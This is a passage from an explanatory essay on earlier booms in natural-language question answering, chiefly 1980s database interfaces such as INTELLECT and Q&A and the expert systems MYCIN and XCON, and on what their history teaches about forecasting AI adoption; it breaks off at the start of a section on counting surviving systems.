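# What earlier natural-language question-answering booms teach about forecasting AI deployment

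## What is a question-answering boom, and what does a deployment forecast predict?

Question answering (QA) means having a computer answer a question asked in ordinary language instead of returning a list of documents. Researchers have worked on it since about 1960. Companies have sold it since the late 1970s, as software that turns typed questions into database queries, programs that give expert advice, websites, voice assistants, IBM's Watson and, since 2022, chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each time, vendors, market analysts and journalists forecast how quickly workplaces would adopt the new products. Most of the products sold less or did less than forecast, though some worked well and lasted for years. People are now making similar forecasts about AI in general, often from similar evidence, and the record of the earlier forecasts is one of the few available checks on them.

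### Questions, answers and advice

Hirschman and Gaizauskas (2001), in *Natural language question answering*, describe the aim of question answering as a quick, short answer to an everyday question, with enough context for the user to check it. The answer may come from a database, an encyclopedia or the open web. The research is much older than the business. BASEBALL, a program from 1961, used stored results from one American League season to answer questions such as which team had beaten the Red Sox on 5 July, and by 1965 a survey of the field covered fifteen English-language systems.

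Companies first sold question answering as natural-language interfaces, software that translates a typed question into a database query or command. *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1995) gives an example in which a company keeps one table of employees and their departments, and another of departments and their managers. To list each employee's manager, someone has to write a query in SQL, the standard database language, that joins the two tables wherever the departments match. With a natural-language interface, the user types the request in English and the software builds the query.

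It is not always clear what counts as a question-answering (QA) system. Ask Jeeves, a website founded in 1996, invited visitors to type whole questions but returned documents. Prager (2006), in *Open-Domain Question–Answering*, thought it debatable whether this made it a true QA system, but added that a user who spots the answer in the summary under a link typically would not care. The user's view is the better test for a study of forecasts, because the forecasts concerned what customers would do with the product.

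Expert systems seem a stranger inclusion. An expert system is a program that applies hand-written if-then rules, taken from human specialists, to a narrow problem. The standard example is MYCIN, which a Stanford team built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections. One of its rules was roughly: if the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence (0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1) that it is *Bacteroides*. According to van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, the program eventually had about 500 rules. It worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it retrieved every rule that could bear on the identity, looked for the facts those rules needed, and asked the doctor for any fact that no other rule could supply. After about fifty questions it printed its diagnosis, and after a few more it printed a drug and a dose.

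In a MYCIN consultation, the doctor supplied facts, mostly by answering the program's questions, and received advice. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* reprints the team's first grant application, from October 1973, which already describes observations "entered by the physician in response to computer-generated questions". But the doctor also began with a question of his own, what to give the patient, and the advice answered it. At the end of a consultation he could also type a question in plain English, such as whether blood is a sterile site, and the program would match the question's keywords against its rules. A buyer in 1985 who wanted a machine to consult in place of a specialist had little reason to care whether the user or the program asked the questions.

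### The four booms

A question-answering boom is a period in which companies and investors invest in question-answering products because they expect the products to be widely used soon. Investment is the most direct sign of a boom, and the popularity of a research topic is another. Senator (2026) reports in *Implications for AI Research* that typical estimates put investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. For the current boom, he counted the papers at one large AI conference with "large language model" or its abbreviation in the title. There was one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025.

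| Boom | Products | Where the answers came from | Events near its edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1976 to 1992 | Database interfaces; expert systems | A customer's own database; rules taken from specialists | "Expert system" comes into general use about 1975; IBM withdraws its LanguageAccess interface in October 1992 |
| 1996 to 2006 | Question answering on the web | Web pages | Ask Jeeves opens for business; ten years later it is Ask.com |
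| 2011 to 2022 | Watson, voice assistants, chatbots | Text collections, databases, scripted replies | Watson wins the television quiz *Jeopardy!*; ChatGPT appears |
| Late 2022 onwards | Language models | Patterns learned from text, often with a search added | ChatGPT appears in November 2022; the boom is still running in December 2026 |

A language model, the basis of ChatGPT and similar assistants, is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The dates in the table are rough because products outlive their booms. The first row combines two lines of business that had different customers and went wrong in different ways.

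Senator distinguishes three ways a boom can end: disillusionment, when inflated hopes fail and funding disappears; realism, when hopes fade slowly and the technology becomes one component among others; and explosion, when events meet or exceed the hopes, as he thinks happened with the internet. He classifies expert systems as a case of disillusionment and doesn't rule out explosion for language models.

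### Five things that forecasts confuse

A prediction that "hospitals will have AI by 2030" could refer to any of five different events.

1. A demonstration. The builders show the system working, usually on questions they picked or in a setting they control.
2. A benchmark score. Someone runs the system on a fixed set of questions and counts the right answers. This measures capability, meaning what a system can do under test conditions. Concordance, the share of cases in which a system's recommendation matches that of a panel of doctors, is a score of this kind even when the cases come from a real hospital.
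3. A product on sale. A customer can sign a contract for it.
4. Adoption, the share of possible users who use the technology. The figure depends heavily on what counts as use.
5. A measurable effect on work or profit, such as fewer errors, shorter queues or lower costs.

Deployment falls between the third and the fourth. It means that an organisation has put a system into routine use on real work, beyond a demonstration or pilot, whereas adoption is measured across a whole population.

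Suppose a hospital with 400 doctors buys a system that answers questions about drug doses, after a smooth demonstration and a test in which it answered 460 of 500 questions correctly. A year later, 380 doctors have an account, 60 have opened the system in the past month, and 12 open it on most working days. A forecaster who wrote "this hospital will adopt AI for dosing within a year" was right about the purchase, but the adoption rate is 95% counting accounts, 15% counting monthly users, and 3% counting regular users. Dosing errors are as frequent as before, so the forecaster cannot claim that the system reduced them.

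If 30% of a country's hospitals buy the system, and 15% of the doctors in each of them open it monthly, a survey of hospitals would put adoption at 30% and a survey of doctors would put it at about 4.5%, assuming the hospitals are of similar size. The press could report either number as "adoption of AI in hospitals". Counting contracts can also understate use, because it misses doctors who consult a free chatbot on their own phones.

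Each step can fail for its own reasons. Between the demonstration and the benchmark, the usual problem is brittleness, meaning that a system fails sharply on inputs slightly different from those its builders foresaw. This problem doesn't show in a demonstration if the builder chooses the questions. Hirschman and Gaizauskas mention systems that relied on words like "who" to decide what type of answer to look for, and that could fail when the user typed "name the first president" instead of "who was the first president".

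Benchmarks have weaknesses too. From 1999 the main test of question answering was a track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation run by the US standards institute NIST. Spärck Jones (2003), in *Is question answering a rational task?*, reported that the best system in 2002 got 83% of the questions right and the eleventh-best got 29%. The top score was therefore a poor guide to whatever system a customer might buy. She also doubted that many questions have one right answer. When the question was "Where is the Taj Mahal?", the assessors accepted Agra, but someone planning a weekend in Atlantic City, where a casino had the same name, would want a different answer. The computer scientist Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, points out that a newer model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

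Many AI products in radiology are on sale without published evidence that they affect diagnosis or treatment. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) reviews the published studies of 173 AI products for reading medical images, which were all those that met its criteria and held a European safety certificate in March 2023. It grades the studies on a six-level scale that runs from technical feasibility and accuracy to effects on the doctor's diagnosis, the treatment, the patient's health and the cost to society. Of the 173 products, 66% had at least one peer-reviewed paper, but only 31% had evidence at the third level (diagnosis) or above. In 2020, the figures for a smaller set of 100 products were 36% and 18%. Even the 31% slightly overstates how well proven the products are, because a study can reach the third level by showing that radiologists read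 scans better with the software than without it, without following a single patient. A product with no published study may still have a benefit, but a buyer in 2023 could not infer that a product had an effect from the fact that it was legally on sale.

A technology can also be widely adopted and have little effect. Its effect depends partly on depth of use, meaning how often, and for how much of their work, adopters use it. Narayanan compares an early figure of 40% of US adults using generative AI with an estimate that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Both figures can be true, and a productivity forecast has to start from the share of working hours.

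Narayanan divides the path a little differently, into capabilities, products, early adoption and adaptation, the stage when organisations rearrange their work around the technology. He assigns each stage its own measure: benchmarks for capabilities, studies of people working with and without the tool for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic statistics for adaptation. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, he and Sayash Kapoor argue from this that AI's effects will be slow and gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly. Others expect much faster change, and they can accept the same stages while believing that a good enough system would pass through all of them in a year or two.

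### What makes a forecast checkable

In a 1985 forecast quoted by Androutsopoulos and colleagues, the research firm Ovum predicted, "By 1987 a natural language interface should be a standard option" for users of database software. It also predicted a reasonable choice of products. The forecast gives a date and, loosely, a population, but it gives no quantity (standard on how many packages, and at what price?) and no source that could settle whether it came true. Even so, it was wrong about adoption. Ovum was roughly right that products would be on sale, since several did reach the market, but a decade later Androutsopoulos and colleagues still classed such interfaces as exotic.

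A checkable forecast needs a quantity, a date, a population and a source that will show whether it was right. Ovum could have written that by 31 December 1987 at least five of the ten best-selling database packages in the United States would include an English-language interface in the basic price, according to the vendors' price lists. That would have been easy to check, but it would still have been a forecast about products. A forecast of adoption would need a different population, such as office workers with access to a database, and a survey of how often they type questions in English.

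Forecasters have long been careless about making predictions that can be checked. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for old predictions to score and found many that nobody could judge. One, from 1964, was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. It came true in quite different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. By contrast, a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is easy to judge. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. Someone predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants in 2000, but the researchers who tried to check this found two sources, neither with figures for that exact year.

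The forecasting platform Metaculus asks its question writers to apply a test it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A clairvoyant given the question should be able to say definitively whether the event happened. "Will doctors embrace AI?" fails this test. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* also call for defined terms, stated units and a fallback in case the chosen source stops publishing. Even common words can make a question ambiguous. Rethink Priorities' *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. When it fell due at the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as "regularly" selling a dish, or as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to settle it. "Regularly uses AI" is ambiguous in the same way.

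Naming a source can lead the forecaster to predict the source instead of the truth, as Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* points out. For example, if a survey starts counting the AI features built into office software, its adoption figure can jump even though nobody has changed what they do. A forecast should also include a probability, because without one nobody can tell whether the forecaster did well. Muehlhauser notes that a forecaster who is right half the time has done well if she claimed 50% confidence and badly if she claimed 90%.

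### Base rates

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases. If 4 of 20 earlier products reached routine use within five years, a forecast for the twenty-first should start near 20% and move only for good reasons. The planning scholar Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, built a method for large construction projects on this idea, because planners who reason from the details of their own project tend to be too optimistic. Choosing the set is hard, and *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes it as taking "both art and science". A medical chatbot belongs with question-answering products, with hospital software and with free consumer apps, and each set would give a different rate. The method can also miss an unprecedented outcome, which enthusiasts for language models say they are seeing. There is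 even less evidence about whole booms, since only three have finished. Suppose all three fell short of their forecasts. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, then gives the fourth a (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) chance, or 80%, of falling short too. The rule assumes that the fourth boom has the same underlying chance of falling short as the others, which is disputed.

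## Why did asking databases questions in English stay a niche product?

Natural-language interfaces to databases seemed to have the easiest job of all the question-answering products. A database holds a limited set of facts, so only a limited set of questions makes sense, and researchers expected this to keep the language manageable. In *Natural language interfaces to databases*, Copestake and Spärck Jones (1990) reviewed a decade of commercial systems and concluded that the work had proved much harder than expected and that practical use was "certainly not widespread". Many of the systems did turn English questions into correct queries. How the translation worked and who had to prepare it help explain why most customers managed without them.

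### From a typed question to a query

Androutsopoulos and colleagues explain the method with a simplified version of LUNAR, a system from the early 1970s that answered questions about moon rocks. Their example question is "which rock contains magnesium".

The software needs a vocabulary and a grammar. For each word in the vocabulary, the builders record a part of speech and a meaning in terms of the database, so "rock" is a noun that stands for the condition that some item X is a rock. The grammar here is a handful of rules about word order. A sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, a noun phrase is "which" or "what" followed by a noun, and a verb phrase is a verb followed by a noun. The software then parses the question, meaning that it looks for a way to build it from these rules. It finds one, with "which rock" as the noun phrase and "contains magnesium" as the verb phrase.

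Each piece of the parse has a translation. "Which" becomes an instruction to run through every X, "rock" becomes the condition that X is a rock, and "contains magnesium" becomes the condition that X contains magnesium. Together they make a formal query: for every X that is a rock, if X contains magnesium, print X. The database system runs it and returns a list. Commercial products had to produce SQL or something similar, which is harder because the parts of an SQL query don't match the parts of an English sentence neatly.

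Some products, such as Symantec's Q&A, paraphrased a request in English to show the user what they were about to do. This was useful because a misread question can still produce a plausible answer. Androutsopoulos and colleagues mention a cruder interface that looked for patterns of words without using a grammar. Given the request "titles of employees in los angeles", it took "in" for the postal abbreviation of Indiana and printed the state where each employee worked.

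If the question is reworded as "which rocks contain magnesium", the toy system rejects it because neither "rocks" nor "contain" is in its vocabulary. Adding the two words would fix that, but "Is there magnesium in any rock?" would need new grammar rules as well. The same grammar also accepts the nonsensical "which rock emits magnesium", because every word is in the vocabulary and the order is right. Builders could prevent this by writing the subject matter into the grammar, so that only words for radiation may follow "emits", but then they had to write a new grammar for each new subject.

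Full-size systems had far more rules and failed in the same way. One called MASQUE could answer "What are the capitals of the countries bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden?" but not the same question without the second "bordering".

The wording of a question can also differ greatly from the structure of the tables that hold the answer. Copestake and Spärck Jones give the example "Who teaches Smith mathematics?", put to a university database that doesn't directly record who teaches whom. The query has to find Smith in the list of people, look up Smith's courses, keep those that count as mathematics, find who lectures on them, and look up the lecturers' names in the list of people. The main attraction of the interface was that the user could type one English verb instead of specifying these steps. But somebody first had to tell the software what "teach" meant in this database, and that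 both "Basic Maths" and "Algebra" were mathematics.

### INTELLECT and Q&A

Artificial Intelligence Corporation, a Massachusetts company, began developing INTELLECT, an interface for IBM databases, in 1976 and first installed it commercially in 1981. According to Johnson's *Natural Language Computing*, a summary of the 1985 Ovum report that predicted such interfaces would soon be standard, the company averaged about 70 installations a year from 1981 to 1984, or between 200 and 300 in total, and then the rate doubled. Mainframe interfaces like INTELLECT typically cost tens of thousands of dollars. IBM took a licence to sell it. Johnson saw the doubling as a sign of accelerating progress, though he granted that the absolute numbers were small next to the potential.

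In 1981 Crout, who worked for the company, described how it tested INTELLECT. A program shuffled between 20 and 50 phrases into many different orders, with and without the connecting words, and ran the results through INTELLECT. Staff then read the transcript for misinterpretations. Many of the test questions were deliberately not proper English, because practised users typed only the few words that mattered to save keystrokes. Beginners could not tell simple retrieval from more complicated processing, so they asked for things the system could not do. Crout conceded that as the company added calculations and sorting, it became harder to describe to a beginner what INTELLECT would accept.

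Symantec aimed for the low end of the market with Q&A, which it launched in September 1985. The program cost $299 and ran on the IBM PC. It combined a file manager, a report generator, a word processor, a spelling checker and an "intelligent assistant" that took commands and questions in English. Gary Hendrix, who led the project, had worked on LADDER, a research system at SRI International in California. In *Bringing Natural Language Processing to the Microcomputer Market*, Hendrix recalls wanting to build a LADDER for the Apple computer, although LADDER's code was more than 100 times larger than the Apple's memory.

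Most of the detail about how people used Q&A comes from a second paper by Hendrix (1986). The program had been in the top ten of a major distributor's best-seller list since February of that year and had reached second place. When he wrote, it was third, behind dBASE III and Lotus 1-2-3. About half of the active users used the English module regularly. At least 10% of the customers his company polled avoided the English module because they found it intimidating to teach the program new words. These usage figures come from the vendor's own polls, which Hendrix calls straw polls, and he gives no sample sizes. The figure for active users also leaves out buyers who weren't using the program.

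The sales figures don't clearly show demand for querying in English. Hendrix put the price of Q&A's English module at $60 by dividing the package price by its five parts, but customers could not buy the module alone, and he says many used Q&A mostly for word processing. Copestake and Spärck Jones thought Q&A sold well at least partly because its other functions compared well with those of competing products. But Hendrix also observed, in favour of English, that users seemed content to find any wording that worked and did not much mind if their first attempt failed.

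### What held the market back

Moving an interface to a new database was expensive. *Building Usable Menu-Based Natural Language Interfaces To Databases*, a 1983 paper by Thompson, Ross and colleagues at Texas Instruments, reported that a specialist needed a day to set up a bare version of INTELLECT and a month to finish it, and that interfaces generally took weeks to years of a specialist's time. Symantec's Q&A avoided the specialist by picking up words from the customer's data and asking the customer to supply the rest in a module called TEACH. Symantec put more effort into ease of use in TEACH than in any other part of the program, but Hendrix still called it the "weak link". A later product, from Natural Language Inc., cost at least $5,000, plus at least $10,000 for the tools to adapt it. SQL, by contrast, came with the database, and software could largely automate the building of forms.

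Copestake and Spärck Jones concluded that a person working alone with a complex database would almost certainly spend longer setting up a flexible English interface than learning the query language, and would need at least as much skill to do it. The interface made more sense where many occasional users shared one database. But the large organisations that had such databases also had specialists to query them, and giving untrained staff direct access was not a high priority.

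Users also could not tell which questions the interface could handle. Thompson and colleagues describe tests of a research system called PLANES, which failed on about a third of even the simple questions from users who had been trained on its limits. Those users stopped asking harder questions, many of which it could have handled. A common complaint, according to Androutsopoulos and colleagues, was that users could not tell whether a failure was due to their wording or to missing data. Someone might reword a question about salaries again and again when the database had no salary data. Developers usually responded by collecting the failed questions and adding rules for them. Thompson and colleagues argue that these patchy additions made it even harder for users to guess what would work.

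Johnson put the minimum acceptable success rate at 90%, and added that a person can always find a phrase that defeats the system and use it as a pretext for ignoring the system. Published trials often fell short of 90%. *Natural Language for Database Queries* (Vassiliou, Jarke and colleagues, 1983) lists several. PLANES handled 275 of 402 queries correctly (68%). TQA, an IBM system used in a city planning department, received 788 queries in twelve months, only about fifteen a week, and completed 513 of them (65%). Harris, the creator of INTELLECT, reported 80% to 90% for its predecessor.

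Competing interfaces did not have this problem. Someone filling in a form can see every question it allows. In query by example, the user types a name into one column of an empty table and marks the column to be printed. Copestake and Spärck Jones report that interfaces in this style were much more popular on small computers. Thompson and colleagues offered a compromise, in which the user built an English sentence by picking phrases from menus. The menus showed only the phrases that could legally come next, so users could not enter a sentence that the software could not process. The English was stilted, but the system took far less work to set up, and a user could create a simple interface by choosing which tables it should cover.

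Johnson also noticed that the cheaper products, which relied on pattern matching, were good for demonstrations. Customers liked being able to use them at once, "even if they then choose to rely on conventional interfaces for real use".

### English against SQL

The most careful comparison was a joint study by New York University and IBM. *A Field Evaluation of Natural Language for Data Retrieval* (Jarke, Turner and colleagues, 1983) describes a database of the university's business school alumni and their gifts, which staff could query in either SQL or English. The English system was a prototype from IBM's research centre in Heidelberg, according to Vassiliou, Jarke and Stohr. Deans and fundraisers were meant to use it themselves but had neither the time nor the patience, so the researchers paid eight young people with a little computing experience to answer the deans' real requests. Half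 learned the English system first and half learned SQL first, and they swapped after about six weeks.

The restricted English also took some learning. The model answer for finding Californian alumni whose last names began with S used the phrase "whose last name is like S%", with a percent sign borrowed from SQL.

Over 87 tasks and 1,081 queries, users solved 44.2% of the SQL tasks essentially correctly and 17.1% of the English ones. Bugs in the prototype hurt the English results early on, and in the second half the gap narrowed to 50% for SQL and 30% for English. English queries were a third as long, but users needed about 50% more of them per task, so tasks took about the same time, 120 minutes in English and 108 in SQL. All eight users preferred SQL. They found it predictable, whereas a small change to a working English query could make it fail for no clear reason. Five of them were later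 free to choose, and used SQL for 26 of 30 tasks, including most of those the researchers had designed to suit English.

A trial in which eight people used a buggy prototype over noisy telephone lines cannot settle whether English is a good way to query a database. One of the eight accounted for more than half of the successful English tasks. The researchers also froze the vocabulary throughout, and they blamed about 18% of the failures on omissions in their setup of the application. Researchers reported success rates above 80% in trials of the system's German version, including one in which the vocabulary was adjusted along the way.

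The study is more useful for comparing the same two languages on paper and at work. The eight users took a written test before the field trial, and a larger written experiment followed. Jarke and colleagues graded the queries from all three on the same scale.

| Setting | Essentially correct queries, English | Essentially correct queries, SQL |
|---|---|---|
| First written test | 71.1% | 67.3% |
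| Second written test | 44.6% | 53.3% |
| Field trial | 22.3% | 45.6% |

English scored 49 points lower in the field than in the first test, and SQL 22 points lower, though the two had been about even in the first test. Jarke and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the complexity of real work and to generous grading in the laboratory, and they warn that the settings differed in other ways too. Even the field scores overstate how well both systems worked, because they are based on what the user typed, not what the system returned. Only 3.8% of the English queries and 13.8% of the SQL queries returned essentially correct output.

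English performed better in a later experiment. Androutsopoulos and colleagues describe a test in which 55 people, from novices to programmers, tried SQL, a graphical interface and a commercial English product. None was best overall. English seemed better for questions that combined many tables and for questions unlike those in the training. The system was better and the group larger than in the earlier experiment, so this test is probably stronger evidence of what English interfaces could do by the end of the 1980s. But matching SQL overall gave customers who already had it little reason to buy a product that cost thousands of dollars and needed weeks of preparation.

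### A modest success

In *Natural Language Interfaces*, Sondheimer opened a 1988 conference panel by saying that the decade had produced commercially successful products. Q&A had sold more than 100,000 copies worldwide and worked in several languages. INTELLECT's annual user conference drew hundreds of people. Lotus sold an English interface called HAL for its spreadsheet. Sondheimer's panelists had built these products, so he had reason to be generous, but he also said that the field had failed to develop the "immense market" that the popular press had predicted. Seven years later, Androutsopoulos and colleagues still listed INTELLECT and Q&A among the products on sale.

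The interfaces found buyers, and some of them lasted. The strongest case for success is Q&A and HAL, which added English to software that people already wanted for other reasons. Hendrix wrote that users "do not care about NL interfaces" and only want to get a job done. This supports a forecast that English would become a useful extra in some popular programs, but gives little support to a forecast that most people would stop using forms and query languages.

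Low expectations also helped the panel's products. Hendrix had worried that buyers would expect too much, but was relieved to find that most people in the industry expected less than Q&A delivered, because earlier AI products had been oversold.

### The same task in 2026

Language models have removed much of the brittleness. Developers no longer have to write separate rules for "contain" and "contains", and a model can often work out from the table names what "teach" must involve. Benchmarks pair English questions with correct SQL. One of the harder ones, BIRD, uses databases with complicated structures and untidy entries. *Towards More Realistic Natural Language Queries in Text-to-SQL Benchmarks* (Dörschner, Jäkel and Binnig, 2026) reports that the leading system had reached 80% on BIRD by the middle of 2026, not far behind human experts.

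Critics doubt that the benchmark questions are realistic. In older benchmarks such as Spider, the question writers could see the exact table and column names and used them. For some newer benchmarks, including Spider 2.0 and BEAVER, the writers began with an SQL query and described it in words, so every question is certain to have an SQL translation.

Dörschner and colleagues studied what people ask a database when nobody steers them towards SQL. They gave 80 students a rough description of a database and a problem to solve with it, such as choosing which researchers to collaborate with. Of the 887 questions the students wrote, only 36% could be turned into a single clear SQL query. About 49% were ambiguous, and about 15% had no possible translation given the database. One student asked which departments had the least diversity, without saying diversity of what. The share of clear questions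 did not rise after the students attended lectures on SQL.

These percentages describe the questions, not any model's performance. As a rough illustration, a system that translated 80% of the clear questions correctly and none of the others would answer about 29% of what the students asked. A real system could do better by asking what the user meant, or by stating its assumption before it answered, much as Q&A did with its paraphrase. The students also had no real database in front of them, and an employee who knew the company's data would probably ask more precise questions.

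To learn how much people use such systems at work, a forecaster would need logs like the city planning department's, recording how often staff ask questions and how often they get a usable answer. Hendrix wrote in 1986 that his field "desperately needs to discover" how people were really using these systems, and that Symantec could not afford to find out. Dörschner and colleagues report that there is still hardly any research on how people who don't know SQL ask questions of a database.

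## Why did most expert systems disappear when many of them worked?

While Symantec and its rivals sold programs that let people query databases in English, other companies sold expert systems, which gave advice by drawing conclusions from stored facts. Some of these systems matched specialists in tests or saved their owners a lot of money. Yet a researcher who traced a group of commercial systems from a 1987 catalogue found that most had fallen out of use by 1992. The companies that sold the tools and computers for building expert systems also did badly, for partly different reasons.

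### Rules, an inference engine and an interview

An expert system consists mainly of a knowledge base, which holds the rules, and an inference engine, the program that determines which rules to apply and in what order. Suppose a garage wants a program to advise drivers whose cars will not start, and begins with three rules.

1. If the engine does not turn over and the headlights are dim, the battery is flat.
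2. If the battery is flat and more than four years old, it is worn out.
3. If the battery is worn out, fit a new one.

A driver asks what to do. Like MYCIN, the inference engine works backwards from that goal, a method called backward chaining. Rule 3 could supply the advice, but only if the battery is worn out. Rule 2 could establish that from the battery's age and whether it is flat, and Rule 1 could establish that it is flat from the state of the car's engine and headlights. No rule covers the battery's age, the engine or the headlights, so the program asks the driver, who answers that the engine is silent, the lights are dim and the battery is five years old. All three rules now apply, and the program recommends a new battery. An inference engine can also run forwards, from the known facts to whatever follows from them.

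The next driver gives the same three answers, but her battery is healthy and the trouble is a corroded cable clamp. No rule mentions clamps, so the program doesn't check them and again recommends a new battery. Its advice looks as reliable as it did the first time. The garage can repair rule 1 by adding "and the clamps are clean", but it then needs another rule for dirty clamps. Someone also has to check every other rule that depends on the battery being flat, which takes a minute with three rules.

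Because the two parts are separate, a builder can keep the inference engine and replace the rules. The MYCIN team did this with EMYCIN, which was MYCIN without its medical knowledge, and people used it to build systems for lung tests, electronics and tax advice. Companies later sold similar empty systems, called shells, and left the customer to supply the rules.

The hard part of building an expert system was knowledge engineering, which meant finding out what a specialist knows and putting it into a form the program can use. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, advised builders to collect five to ten test cases and watch the specialist solve them, because people describe their own methods poorly. The knowledge engineer then writes down the steps and works through a case using only those notes, while the specialist points out what is missing. For Pride, a Xerox program that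 helped engineers design the paper path inside copiers, this produced more than 20 closely typed pages and over 100 pages of appendixes before anyone wrote any code. The choice of specialist also mattered. The builders of a program that interpreted oil well measurements learned late in the project that their expert worked very differently from others in the field.

### MYCIN: as good as the specialists, and never on a ward

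MYCIN, the Stanford program that advised doctors on infections, had an unusually careful test. An earlier evaluation had been hard to interpret, partly because the judges knew which advice came from the program, so Yu, Fagan and colleagues ran a blinded one, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A doctor who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, and the researchers wrote a detailed summary of each. MYCIN prescribed drugs from the summaries, as did five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a postdoctoral fellow in infectious diseases, a hospital resident and a medical student, who had no time limit and could use textbooks freely. The treatment each patient had actually received was the tenth prescription.

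Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, which the researchers had put in random order and one format. The specialists did not know that one prescriber was a computer program. Each specialist rated a prescription acceptable if it matched what they would have prescribed or if they thought it a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (out of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
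|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment the patients received | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored 65%, against an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists. Neither score is high, because the evaluators disagreed with each other. In one case, four evaluators would have prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, and the other four rejected it because they wanted a second drug as well. MYCIN beat the best Stanford specialist by two ratings out of 80, on only ten cases, so the test supports only the claim that it was about as good as the specialists. The test also started from a finished summary. In practice, someone would have to examine the patient, decide what was relevant and type it in.

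The team planned from the start to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and it stopped developing the medical rules in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the team's book on the project, explains why. A consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, some of which were already on other computers in the same building, and the number of questions grew with every addition to the rules. Most doctors would rather phone a specialist. The program ran only on the kind of computer found in research laboratories, and the team did not want to rewrite it for smaller machines. MYCIN covered only blood infections and meningitis, too narrow a range to justify the expense.

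Other reasons had little to do with the program. The team worked in a teaching hospital, where doctors had less need of help with antibiotics, or at least did not want it. Doctors who might have needed it worked elsewhere, and the team did not see them daily. Medical funding agencies wanted something they could send to hospitals, and after the first three years only the AI side of the project received money. Doctors were also still responsible for what they prescribed, so they would not follow advice they could not understand. MYCIN could show the rules behind a conclusion, but the builders admit that some of these explanations were hard to understand.

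No ward trial took place, so nobody observed doctors rejecting the program, and these are the builders' judgements about what would have happened. The team got further with ONCOCIN, a later system for managing cancer treatment, whose screen imitated the paper form doctors already filled in. The team describes this as its first evidence that doctors would use such an aid, in a carefully chosen setting.

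### XCON: a program in the order department

Digital Equipment Corporation, a large American computer maker, had a problem that suited rules much better. An order for one of its VAX computers included about 90 components, such as cabinets, disk drives and cables, with many constraints on how they could fit together. Orders often left out a part the machine needed. Digital had failed three times to automate the checking with ordinary programs.

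The fourth attempt was a rule-based program by John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, first called R1 and later XCON (McDermott 1980, *R1*). The program read a customer's order, looked up each component in a database and then applied rules that each gave the next step for a particular situation in a partly finished configuration. One rule, simplified, connected a certain type of disk drive to two controllers if the drive had none and two suitable ones were free. Each step created a new situation, which triggered another rule. An average order took about 1,056 steps and two and a half minutes of computing. The program then printed diagrams for the technician who assembled the machine. In 1980 it had 772 rules, 480 of them for configuration itself.

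In late 1979, six experts checked the program's output on 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each, and found 12 errors in its knowledge. After the developers corrected the rules, the program configured the same orders without mistakes, but this is weak evidence of how it would handle new ones. From January to June 1980 it configured more than 500 orders. By 1986, according to Bobrow and colleagues, it was configuring over 97% of the orders for VAX-11 machines. This shows that the program was widely used, but not how many of its configurations needed correcting.

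Bobrow and colleagues give no figure for XCON's savings, but they had heard that it repaid its development cost every few months, and they estimated that it took more than 50 person-years of work. If that means every four months, Digital was saving the equivalent of roughly 150 person-years of work a year. The claim is second-hand, but it is clear how XCON saved money. Customers paid once their machines worked, so a missing part delayed payment.

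XCON avoided most of what had stopped MYCIN. Its input was an order that Digital already had, so nobody had to answer fifty questions. Digital both paid for the program and benefited from it. The staff who had configured machines by hand kept the interesting problems and lost the repetitive ones, and were more satisfied, according to Bobrow and colleagues. Even so, Digital nearly cancelled the project three times. The word "expert" had led people in the company to expect a finished product, and the prototype kept making mistakes. The project survived partly because Digital set up a group to sort the reported problems by cause and made a named person responsible for fixing each type.

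The work of updating XCON never ended. As the program grew from about 750 rules to about 3,500, roughly half of the new rules refined what it already did, about 35% covered new machines and other functions, and 15% extended the task to things like laying out cables. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had reached 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or around 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so Digital was rewriting it in RIME, a new language designed to make changes easier.

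A commenter on Software Memories' *AI memories*, a blog history of the industry, says he helped move XCON into use at Digital and gives one reason for the difficulty. The inference engine was supposed to choose the best rule at each moment, so that a developer could add a rule without worrying about the others. But he recalls that new rules often sent the program into an endless loop that took hours to trace. The developers added a counter that forced the rules to run in a fixed order, which gave up much of the advantage of using rules. This is one person's memory, decades later, but it fits what Soloway and colleagues found. XCON was still in commercial use in 1989, when *A Natural History of Expert Systems* described it as one of the most successful expert systems ever built.

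### Counting the survivors

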